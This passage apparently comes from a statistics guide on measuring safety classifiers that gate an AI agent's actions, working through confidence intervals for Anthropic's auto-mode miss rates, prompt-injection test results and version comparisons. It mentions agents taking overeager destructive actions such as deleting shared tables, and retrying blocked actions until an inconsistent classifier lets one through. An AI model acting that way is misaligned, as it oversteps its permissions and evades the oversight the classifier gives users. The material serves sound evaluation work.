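Here C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* actions out of *n*. If the true miss rate is 17%, a set of 52 risky actions has only a 14% chance of containing exactly 9 misses. It has an 80% chance of containing between 6 and 12 misses, so the same classifier could easily have a measured miss rate of 12% or 23%.

The model assumes that the team fixed *n* in advance, that the labels are right, and that the actions are independent random draws from the population the miss rate is meant to describe. Some actions can be harder than others, as long as the team draws them at random. If several come from the same session or template, they carry less information than independent draws would, and the interval will be too narrow. Running the classifier five times on each of 52 actions gives 260 verdicts, but *n* is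 still 52.

Anthropic's 52 cases aren't a random sample, because someone had to notice each one. A confidence interval for them accounts only for chance variation in which noticed cases ended up in the set.

### Four ways to calculate the interval

The formula in most textbooks is the Wald interval. With *p̂* for the measured rate, the 95% version is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

For 9 misses in 52, *p̂* is 17.3% and the margin is 10.3 points, so the interval runs from 7.0% to 27.6%. The square root is the standard error, which the Wald method calculates from the measured rate. If a sample happens to contain unusually few misses, the estimated rate is too low, and so the margin is too small as well.

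The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate. It includes every *p* for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. If the true miss rate were 29.7%, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and the measured 17.3% would be exactly 1.96 standard errors below it. If the true rate were 9.4%, the standard error would be only 4.0 points, and 17.3% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. Those two rates are the ends of the interval. In general, for *x* misses and *z* = 1.96, they are

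(*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

Since *z*² is about 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the miss rate after adding two imaginary misses and two imaginary catches. The centre here is 10.92 / 55.84, or 19.6%. The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut based on this approximation. It adds two of each to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

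The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the miss rate at which the chance of 9 or fewer misses is 2.5%, and its lower end is the miss rate at which the chance of 9 or more misses is 2.5%. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% under the binomial model, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when the team doesn't want to favour any particular miss rate. After *x* misses in *n*, it gives a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 0.5 and *n* − *x* + 0.5, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. A uniform prior, which treats every miss rate as equally likely, adds 1 to each count instead of 0.5. If one accepts the prior, the true rate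 has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Many people mistakenly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

For Anthropic's 52 cases, the methods give similar results:

| Method | Miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7.0% to 27.6% | 72.4% to 93.0% |
| Wilson | 9.4% to 29.7% | 70.3% to 90.6% |
| Agresti-Coull | 9.2% to 30.0% | 70.0% to 90.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 8.2% to 30.3% | 69.7% to 91.8% |
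| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 8.9% to 29.2% | 70.8% to 91.1% |

The Wilson interval is a good default for a single rate. Clopper-Pearson is better if a rule or contract requires guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, and Bayesian intervals are convenient for combining several uncertain rates. The Wald formula is fine for large counts. *Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve* (Urlus, Baak and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that the formula's normal approximation is good when *n* × *p*(1 − *p*) is at least 10. Anthropic's false-positive rate is well above this threshold, at about 40, but the 52 cases fall below it, at 7.4.

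In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(9, 52).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the Wilson interval, the same call with `method="exact"` returns the Clopper-Pearson interval, and `beta(9.5, 43.5).interval(0.95)` returns the Jeffreys interval.

### Intervals for Anthropic's results

Anthropic published its March 2026 results without intervals, which is common. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported precision, recall or F1 for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. These are the Wilson intervals for all six of Anthropic's figures:

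| | False-positive rate, real traffic (10,000) | Miss rate, real overeager actions (52) | Miss rate, synthetic exfiltration (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% (8.0% to 9.1%) | 6.6% (about 2% to 18%) | 1.8% (1.1% to 2.8%) |
| Both stages | 0.4% (0.3% to 0.5%) | 17% (9% to 30%) | 5.7% (4.4% to 7.3%) |

The interval for the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions is about 20 percentage points wide, while the one for the 0.4% false-positive rate is about a quarter of a point wide. The full classifier might miss as few as one in eleven real overeager actions or as many as three in ten, a large difference for someone deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight. The intervals for real overeager actions and synthetic exfiltration don't overlap, so the gap between their miss rates, 17% and 5.7%, is unlikely to be due to chance.

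Anthropic rounded its percentages, which adds some uncertainty. A false-positive rate of 0.4% could mean 35 to 44 wrong blocks, and allowing for that whole range widens the interval to 0.25% to 0.59%.

The counts in the middle column are inferred from the percentages. Nine is the only number of misses out of 52 that rounds to 17%, but no whole number of misses gives the unexplained 6.6%, so the interval above covers both three and four. An average over repeated runs of the 52 cases could round to 6.6%, but only with at least seven runs. If the 17% is also an average, it corresponds to 8.6 to 9.1 misses per run, so the interval would hardly change.

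### Which methods fail in simulations

A simulation can measure coverage because the researcher chooses the true rate. It draws many samples, calculates an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain that rate.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated test results to measure how often 95% intervals for a language model's success rate contain the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples. Even with 100 examples, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which redraws examples from the dataset many times and uses the spread of the results, also contained it less than 95% of the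 time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained it close to 95% of the time, even for the smallest datasets.

The test somewhat favored the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small sets, but this problem shrank quickly as the sets grew.

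An average over all possible success rates also hides how badly the Wald interval does for good classifiers. Anglin tested fixed rates between 50% and 95% and found much larger failures near the top:

| Method | Coverage, 20 risky examples, recall 95% | Coverage, 10 risky examples, recall 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 66% | 40.1% |
| Simple bootstrap | 66% | 38.1% |

The Wald interval's coverage is low mainly because small samples often contain no misses. A classifier with 95% recall catches 20 of 20 risky examples 36% of the time, and 10 of 10 examples 60% of the time. The Wald interval then runs from 100% to 100% and can't contain the true recall. In Anglin's tests, which used between 10 and 250 examples, coverage never fell below 89% for the Wilson interval or 92.5% for Agresti-Coull. Clopper-Pearson stayed at 95% or above, as its construction guarantees. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull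 because it is simple and slightly conservative.

With 52 examples and a miss rate near 17%, the Wald interval does better, but its coverage depends on the exact true rate. Adding up the binomial probabilities gives these figures:

| True miss rate | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| 18% | 90.8% | 95.2% |

Raising the true rate by one percentage point increases the share of Wald intervals that miss it from 5.6% to 9.2%. When the true rate is 18%, about four fifths of the intervals that miss it are too low, which makes the classifier look better than it is. In a 2001 review quoted in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023), Brown, Cai and DasGupta called the Wald interval's coverage "persistently chaotic and unacceptably poor". They also called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", though for the 52 cases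 it is only about two points wider than the Wilson interval.

### When the classifier misses nothing

A test set with no misses is encouraging, but a team can easily read too much into it. However small the set, the Wald formula gives a miss rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. The simple bootstrap does the same, because resampling a dataset without misses can't produce any. When Bowyer and colleagues recalculated error bars for several models on a 20-question test of tool use, some Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

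A better approach is to ask how high the miss rate could be before a perfect result became surprising. The chance of no misses in *n* risky actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit with one-sided 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions, the exact upper limit on its miss rate would have been 5.6%, and the rule of three gives 5.8%. For 10 actions, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%, so the rule is conservative: it overestimates the limit. A two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail, which raises the limit to about 3.7/*n*. For 52 actions, the exact two-sided limit is 6.8%.

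The rule of three also applies to attack tests. None of Trajectory Labs' 2,160 prompt injection attempts against auto mode succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.14%. If the 0.09% average success rate without permission checks covers the same three models, this result is compatible with auto mode having made no difference.

Bayesian intervals still have some width when there are no misses, but they depend more on the prior. For 0 misses in 52, the upper end is 4.7% with the Jeffreys prior and 6.7% with the uniform prior. Urlus and colleagues found a similar dependence for precision and recall when one of the four outcomes had few counts. A team with few or no misses should state its prior or use Clopper-Pearson, which doesn't need one.

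### How many risky actions to collect

Before collecting cases, a team can work out how many it needs. One goal is to show that recall exceeds some target. The table gives the number of risky actions needed for one-sided 95% confidence, depending on how many misses the team is prepared to allow:

| Recall to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
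| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The first column is the smallest *n* for which recall^*n* is below 5%. These sizes are minimums because they are enough only if the classifier catches every action, and a good classifier can easily miss one. A classifier with a true recall of 97% has only a 17% chance of catching all 59 actions, and one with 99% has a 55% chance. A team that expects a few misses therefore needs a larger set.

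The team also has to choose the row and column before the test. A classifier with exactly 95% recall has about a 5% chance of catching all 59 actions. If the team tries again with a fresh set after a failure, the classifier's chance of passing at least one of the two tests rises to almost 10%.

Another goal is to estimate recall within a chosen margin. Turning the Wald formula around gives

risky actions needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin²

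Estimating a recall of 83% to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 55 risky actions, and to within five points takes about 217. Anthropic's 52 cases therefore give a margin of about ten points. Halving the margin takes four times as many actions, which are hard to collect when each one has to come from a real session.

The formula is too optimistic when recall is high. Anglin calculated the requirements for the Agresti-Coull interval:

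| Expected recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 85% | 51 | 199 | 786 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

At 95% recall and a margin of five points, the simple formula asks for 73 actions instead of 93.

Even a small margin of error may be too large for the decision a team has to make. Suppose a company requires recall above 80% and its classifier's true recall is 83%. To put the lower end of the interval above 80%, the team needs a margin of three points, which takes about 600 risky actions. Even with that many, the lower end will be above 80% only about half the time, because the measured recall is as likely to be below 83% as above it.

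### Splitting the set into categories

Teams usually want to know what kinds of risky action the classifier misses. Suppose Anthropic's 52 cases divided evenly among its four groups of block rules, with the nine misses spread like this (the split is invented):

| Category | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | 13 of 13 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| Weakening security | 11 of 13 | 85% | 58% to 96% |
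| Misplaced trust | 10 of 13 | 77% | 50% to 92% |
| Bypassing review or affecting others' work | 9 of 13 | 69% | 42% to 87% |

All four intervals overlap between 77% and 87%, so the team can't conclude that the classifier handles data loss perfectly or struggles with the last category. If the classifier missed 17% of actions in every category, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one category had no misses, and a roughly even chance that at least one had four or more. To estimate recall within ten percentage points in each category, the team would need about 55 actions per category, or 220 in all.

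If the four intervals each have 95% coverage and the categories are independent, all four will contain their true values only 81% of the time. Raising this joint coverage to 95% requires about 98.7% confidence for each interval, which widens the interval in the last row to roughly 36% to 90%. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (Yuan and Jiang, 2025) gives a method for calculating joint intervals when a team reports several measures or classifiers from the same test set. The method accounts for how strongly the results depend on each other, to avoid making the intervals wider than necessary.

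With only 13 cases per category, a list of the misses is often more useful than the four percentages. An engineer can read nine transcripts in an afternoon and may find that the misses share a cause.

### An interval for precision

If the team labels a random sample of blocked actions, precision is an ordinary proportion and the Wilson interval works. The interval is harder to calculate when the team derives precision from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence, because all three are uncertain. Putting the worst end of each of their intervals into the formula gives a limit that is too pessimistic, since all three are unlikely to be at their worst at once.

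Simulation handles this well. Suppose a team uses Anthropic's two rates and finds 10 risky actions in a separate random sample of 10,000 to estimate prevalence (the sample is invented). With Jeffreys priors, it would:

1. Draw a recall from a beta distribution with parameters 43.5 and 9.5.
2. Draw a false-positive rate from one with parameters 40.5 and 9,960.5.
3. Draw a prevalence from one with parameters 10.5 and 9,990.5.
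4. Calculate precision from the three values.
5. Repeat this 100,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The estimate is 17%, with an interval from about 9% to 29%. Combining the worst and best ends would have given a wider interval, from 7% to 36%. Urlus and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Tötsch and Hoffmann that similarly describes a classifier's results with three separate binomial distributions.

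Recall contributes very little to the width of this interval. Its own interval is the widest in percentage points, but its error is small relative to its estimate. Recall could be about 15% lower than estimated or 10% higher, while the false-positive rate could be about a quarter lower or a third higher, and the prevalence could be almost half its estimate or nearly double. A team that wants a better precision figure should therefore focus on measuring prevalence, or label some of the blocked actions.

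Often the team has no sample for prevalence, only a guess. Drawing values from an invented distribution would then make the guess look like data. It's clearer to repeat the calculation for several fixed prevalences:

| Prevalence | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 60% to 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 13% to 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.8% |

The steps above draw the three rates separately, which is right only if they come from separate samples. When the team calculates precision and recall from one random sample, both depend on the number of correctly blocked actions, so a sample that happens to include more of them raises both. In that case, Bowyer and colleagues draw the shares of all four outcomes together from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. They use each observed count plus 1 as the distribution's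 parameters and calculate the rates from each draw.

Urlus and colleagues prefer a method without a prior. For each pair in a grid of possible precision and recall values, they compare the probability of the observed counts under that pair with the probability under the best-fitting pair. The pairs that don't fit too much worse form a confidence region on the chart, which is often curved when counts are low. In their simulations, this method worked for test sets as small as 10 records, while a normal approximation was unreliable with fewer than about 10,000. On average, about half the records in those simulations were positive, so the approximation would probably need far larger test sets when risky actions are rare.

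### Why F1 needs its own method

F1 combines precision and recall, so it isn't a share of any fixed group of actions, and the Wilson formula doesn't apply to it directly. Lam and colleagues get around this with a related score, F*, which divides the correctly flagged items by all items that are either positive or flagged. This is an ordinary proportion, and F1 follows from it:

F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

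The team can therefore calculate a Wilson interval for F* and convert both ends to F1. Lam and colleagues demonstrate this on a language model that looked for suggestions among 833 posts from a software forum. The model found 77 suggestions, missed 10 and wrongly flagged 44 other posts. F* is 77 / (77 + 44 + 10), or 58.8%, and its Wilson interval of 50.2% to 66.8% converts to an F1 interval of 66.9% to 80.1%. The sample size is 131 instead of 833 because the calculation excludes the 702 posts that the model correctly didn't flag.

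In simulations with small test sets, this method's coverage was close to 95%, while the Wald version's was well below 95% and Clopper-Pearson's was above it. Those simulations assumed that at least half of all items were positive. Anglin tested rarer positives, at 10% of items, and found that the simple bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage for sets of 30 to 100 items. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four outcomes before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost every condition.

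A large test set doesn't prevent wide confidence intervals when positives are rare or the classifier finds few of them. In Yuan and Jiang's example with 10,000 outcomes, a logistic regression model's accuracy lies between 92.9% and 94.2%, but its F0.5 score, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, could be anywhere from 3% to 15%.

The F* shortcut also requires a single random sample, because the ratio of missed risky actions to wrongly blocked harmless ones has to match real traffic. Anthropic's 52 and 10,000 actions are separate sets, so the shortcut doesn't apply to them. A team with sets like these can calculate F1 in the same simulation it uses for precision. With prevalence fixed at 1 in 1,000, auto mode's F1 is about 28%, with an interval from the low twenties to the mid-thirties.

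## When a set holds fewer independent examples than it seems

Suppose an agent deletes five tables from a shared database in one session, and the classifier allows all five deletions because it mistook one message from the user for permission. The tester records five misses, but all five come from one misjudgement, so they are little better than one miss as evidence of how the classifier will handle other users and requests. The same problem arises when a tester runs the classifier five times on one action, rewords one request in five ways, or puts five file names into one template. The usual confidence interval formulas treat the five results in each case as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, uses Hurlbert's term for this mistake, "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

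### Correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results within a group are, compared with results from different groups. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

correlation = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If the groups are sessions, a correlation of 0 means that two actions from one session are no more alike than two from different sessions, and a correlation of 1 means that every action in a session gets the same result. If the correlation is 0.5 and the classifier misses 20% of risky actions overall, then once it has missed one action in a session, it has a 60% chance of missing each other risky action in that session.

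The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the measured rate. For groups of *m* examples, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect. If the groups differ in size, Anglin recommends using their average size for *m* as a reasonable approximation.

Even a low correlation matters when the groups are large. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the prompts in attack benchmarks often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 prompts give about as much information as 147 independent ones.

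Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. MGSM poses each maths problem in several languages, and accounting for these groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That is a design effect of about 3.5, so the test's 2,500 questions were worth about 700 independent ones. In two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large in one and only 1.10 times as large in the other. A team therefore has to estimate the correlation from its results rather than guess it from the test's format.

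Anthropic hasn't said whether any of its 52 overeager actions came from the same session. If they came in pairs with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 35, and the interval for the 17% miss rate would widen from 9–30% to 8–33%.

Whether actions from the same session need this correction depends on how the team drew its sample. In one of Anglin's simulations, ordinary intervals had the right coverage for 1,200 texts drawn at random from a pool of 120,000, even though the pool had only 2,000 authors. A team that draws individual actions at random from all its traffic can likewise use the ordinary formulas, but a team that draws sessions and labels every risky action in them needs the correction.

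### 720 attempts on 72 scenarios

Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, which Anthropic published in August 2026, shows how much the choice of unit matters. The 720 attempts on each Claude model, none of which succeeded, came from only 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each tried 10 times. The one-sided 95% upper limit (the exact version of the rule of three) depends on what counts as a trial:

| One trial is | Trials | Upper limit | What it limits |
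|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt | 720 | 0.4% | The average success rate of more attempts on the same 72 scenarios |
| A scenario | 72 | 4.1% | The share of similar new scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed |

The 0.4% limit applies to how often these 72 attack scenarios would succeed if an attacker kept repeating them. Users are more likely to meet a scenario outside the 72, so the 4.1% limit is the relevant one for them. It limits the chance that at least one of ten attempts on a new scenario succeeds, so it also limits the chance that a single attempt does. The true rate for a single attempt may be much lower, because the limit treats ten failures on a scenario as no stronger evidence than one.

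The 0.14% limit from pooling all 2,160 attempts has the same weakness as the 0.4% one, because all three Claude models were tested on the same 72 scenarios. There may be even fewer than 72 independent examples, because the attacks were all optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and any that rely on the same trick should count as roughly one example.

Results with some successes allow a closer look at the correlation. In the same test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which is 42 out of 720. (OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.) Anthropic didn't publish the results for each scenario, so the correlation could be almost anything:

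| Correlation between attempts on one scenario | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 4.3% to 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 3.9% to 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.9% to 11.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 2.3% to 13.8% |

The 42 successes could come from four scenarios that worked every time and a fifth that worked twice, or from 42 scenarios that worked once each. OpenAI would fix these differently, since the first pattern means a few consistent weaknesses and the second means a slight weakness in most scenarios.

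When no attack succeeds, the results contain no information about the correlation between attempts. A tester can assume a value, but Kaur warns against putting the resulting effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model is better. It gives each scenario its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on the correlation. For the Claude models, if the correlation is 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives an upper limit of 1.4%, while treating the 720 attempts as 131 independent ones gives 2.3%. The 4.1% limit is easier to defend because it needs no assumption about the correlation.

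Successes and trials have to be counted in the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for that share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

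The problem is worse with human red-teamers. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial if the expert adjusts each attempt based on the last. A second trial would require starting over, for example with a different expert.

### What repeated runs measure

Running the classifier again on the same action shows whether it is consistent, but not how it would judge a different action. Miller separates the two kinds of variation in a formula. For *n* actions, each run *K* times,

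variance of the measured rate = (variance between actions + average variance within an action / *K*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the second term, while more actions reduce both. In Miller's example, the success rates of individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

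Repeated runs are still worth doing because they reveal inconsistent decisions, like the ones Gomes and McPeak looked for at Cursor. Inconsistency is also a safety problem, because an agent can try again after a block. If the classifier blocks an action 40% of the time and each decision is independent, an agent that proposes the action three times has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once.

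Most published measurements of this inconsistency come from language models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time, or 6.4% of the time over the whole set. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that verdicts differed between runs about 14% of the time on average for two judges on 29 questions, and 56% of the time for one judge on one reasoning question.

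The share of outcomes that change on an identical rerun depends heavily on how many close calls the set contains. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a share of 21.2%, but for two models deliberately chosen to be almost evenly matched. The paper also cautions that a judge that classifies single items would need its own measurement.

These rates give a rough idea of how much information reruns could add to Anthropic's 52 cases. If the auto mode classifier disagreed with itself 6.4% of the time, the correlation between runs of the same action would be about 0.78. Ten runs of each action would then produce 520 verdicts, but only as much information as about 65 actions run once. Unlimited runs would raise that number to no more than 67. At a disagreement rate of 14%, ten runs would be equivalent to about 93 actions run once. Using *n* = 52 in the interval formulas is therefore cautious,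 but much closer to the effective number of independent examples than 520.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid reruns, because this changes the model under test and may only turn variation within questions into variation between them. When the model answers in a single token, it is better to read the probability it assigns to each answer. This would work for the first stage of auto mode's classifier, but the second stage reasons before it decides, so it would need repeated runs.

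### Calculating an interval for grouped data

A team with grouped examples can calculate an interval in four steps:

1. Remove near-copies, and record how many originals each remaining row stands for.
2. Average the repeated runs, so that each action has one score.
3. Assign each action to a group, such as its session, template or scenario.
4. Calculate the interval with a method that treats the groups, not the actions, as independent.

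The third step takes some judgement. Two sessions from the same incident should go in the same group. In AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues grouped actions by prompt, which gave almost the same interval as ignoring the groups. But the miss rates differed widely between the four jobs, so actions for the same job were alike even when they came from different prompts. Grouping by job would have left only four groups, too few for a useful interval about other kinds of job.

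One option for the fourth step is the cluster bootstrap, which works like the simple bootstrap but redraws whole groups of actions instead of single examples. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes it. The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the actions within each chosen group, which usually widens the interval. Like the simple bootstrap, both methods fail when the classifier misses nothing, so Anglin adds an imaginary group containing one catch and one miss.

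The other option is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula. If there are few groups, the team should first multiply the effective sample size by (1.96 / *t*)², where *t* is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of groups minus one.

Suppose a team has 60 risky actions from 12 sessions, five from each, and the classifier catches 48. The ordinary 95% Wilson interval for recall is 68% to 88%. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the effective sample size is 27. Replacing the usual 1.96 with the *t* value for 12 sessions, 2.20, reduces the effective sample size to about 22 and widens the interval to 59% to 92%.

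Anglin tested these methods on simulated texts by different authors, with a true rate of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1. Here is how often the 95% intervals contained the true rate when each author had written about 30 texts:

| Method | Authors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull, ignoring the groups | 5 to 50 | about 65% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an imaginary group | 20 | 91.7% |
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size only | 20 | 93.0% |
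| Agresti-Coull, also adjusted for few groups | 20 | 94.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with an imaginary group | 20 | 94.7% |

With about three texts per author, the cluster bootstrap with an imaginary group had close to 95% coverage, and the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary. The Wald interval's coverage was too low even after adjustment. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for small groups, and the fully adjusted interval or the hierarchical bootstrap for larger ones. The simulations used only one true rate and one level of correlation, so the methods may do worse on a team's own data. A correlation estimated from a dozen sessions is very rough, so it's worth recalculating the interval with a higher value.

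Miller's clustered standard errors are another common method, but they tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that intervals based on these standard errors were too narrow for small test sets. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, which treats the correlation as unknown, gave them intervals with the right coverage, but the test favoured this model because the data were simulated from it. For no successes in 72 scenarios of ten attempts each, the model gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on the success rate. This limit depends on their prior for the correlation, because the results contain no information about it.

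Collecting actions from more sessions helps more than collecting more actions from each session. In Anglin's calculations for a rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.1, 400 texts give a margin of 4.3 points in groups of 10 and 9.3 points in groups of 50.

### Ten thousand samples from templates

Templates can produce very narrow intervals with almost no effort. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) reports a test of a filter that Metere built for OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent send messages and use tools. For each of four kinds of failure, a script filled in templates to make 10,000 harmless samples and 10,000 harmful ones. The filter classified all 80,000 correctly. With no false positives in 10,000 harmless samples, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is 0.0384%.

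Metere describes this result as a check that the filter covers the patterns it was designed for and "not a generalisation claim". Three of the four kinds of harmful sample contained patterns that the filter's rules match, so a miss would have meant the filter was broken. The templates also had only hundreds of variants for each kind of failure. If there were 300 harmless variants and the filter classified all copies of a variant the same way, the upper limit would be 1.3%, about 33 times as high. Neither limit applies to messages that the templates can't produce.

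To test the filter on less familiar material, Metere asked ten language models to write harmful messages. Many refused or hit usage limits, which left four to six models for each kind of failure. The filter blocked every message that counted as harmful, but a message counted only if the filter blocked it or a second, broader set of patterns matched it. An attack that neither detected would have been left out of the calculation instead of counting as a miss.

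## Comparing two classifiers or two versions

A team that changes its classifier's prompt or underlying model can check whether the new version catches more risky actions by running both versions on the same set and comparing their verdicts action by action. This is more informative than checking whether the two versions' confidence intervals overlap. Suppose version A catches 43 of 52 risky actions, as auto mode did, and version B catches 47 of the same 52. The Wilson intervals, 70% to 91% and 79% to 96%, overlap a lot, but each allows for the chance that the 52 actions happened to be easy or hard, which would affect both versions. Comparing the verdicts action by action removes much of this shared uncertainty.

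### Counting the disagreements

Here is one way the two sets of verdicts could line up (the counts are invented):

| | B caught | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caught | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| A missed | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 5 | 52 |

The 40 actions that both versions caught and the 2 that both missed count equally for A and B, so B's lead of four comes entirely from the 10 actions on which the versions disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses "fix" for a case that only the new version gets right and "break" for one that only the old version gets right. B has 7 fixes and 3 breaks.

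If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often the tosses would split at least as unevenly as they did. With *n* disagreements, of which the smaller group has *k*,

p = 2 × (C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)) / 2^*n*

If the two groups are the same size, p is 1. In the example, *n* is 10 and *k* is 3. The sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, so p is 2 × 176 / 1,024, or 0.34. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. In SciPy, `binomtest(3, 10).pvalue` gives the same answer.

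A p-value of 0.34 doesn't show that the versions are equally good. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from B being 5 points worse to B being 20 points better, so the test has settled very little. To get p below 0.05, B would need a much more lopsided split:

| Breaks | Fixes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |

A smaller test set can therefore give stronger evidence than a larger one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* illustrates the test with 20 cases, of which 8 are fixes and 1 is a break, giving p = 0.04.

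The team has to keep each version's verdict on every action, because the totals alone don't determine the test result. If B had caught everything A caught plus four more, the totals would still be 43 and 47, but p would be 0.13. If the two versions had missed no action in common, p would be 0.42. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise recommends comparing outcomes item by item. *evalci* includes unpaired tests for use when only the totals are public.

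The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would find a difference where none existed. The rate should be close to 5%, but the exact test averaged 2.0% across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the example, that probability is 120 / 1,024, so p drops from 0.34 to 0.23. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within 5% in others. Either version is defensible, but the team should choose one before seeing the results.

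The bootstrap errs in the other direction when there are few disagreements, giving p-values that are too small. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how differently worded requests affect email agents, uses the exact test for this reason. In 20 of its 114 comparisons on one dataset, fewer than ten items changed. If 5 of 52 actions are fixes and none are breaks, resampling the 52 actions gives a p-value of about 0.01, while the exact test gives 0.06. The exact test accounts for the 6% chance that all five changes go the same way by luck, as five coin tosses might. Resampling doesn't, because the sample contains no breaks to draw.

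### How many actions a comparison needs

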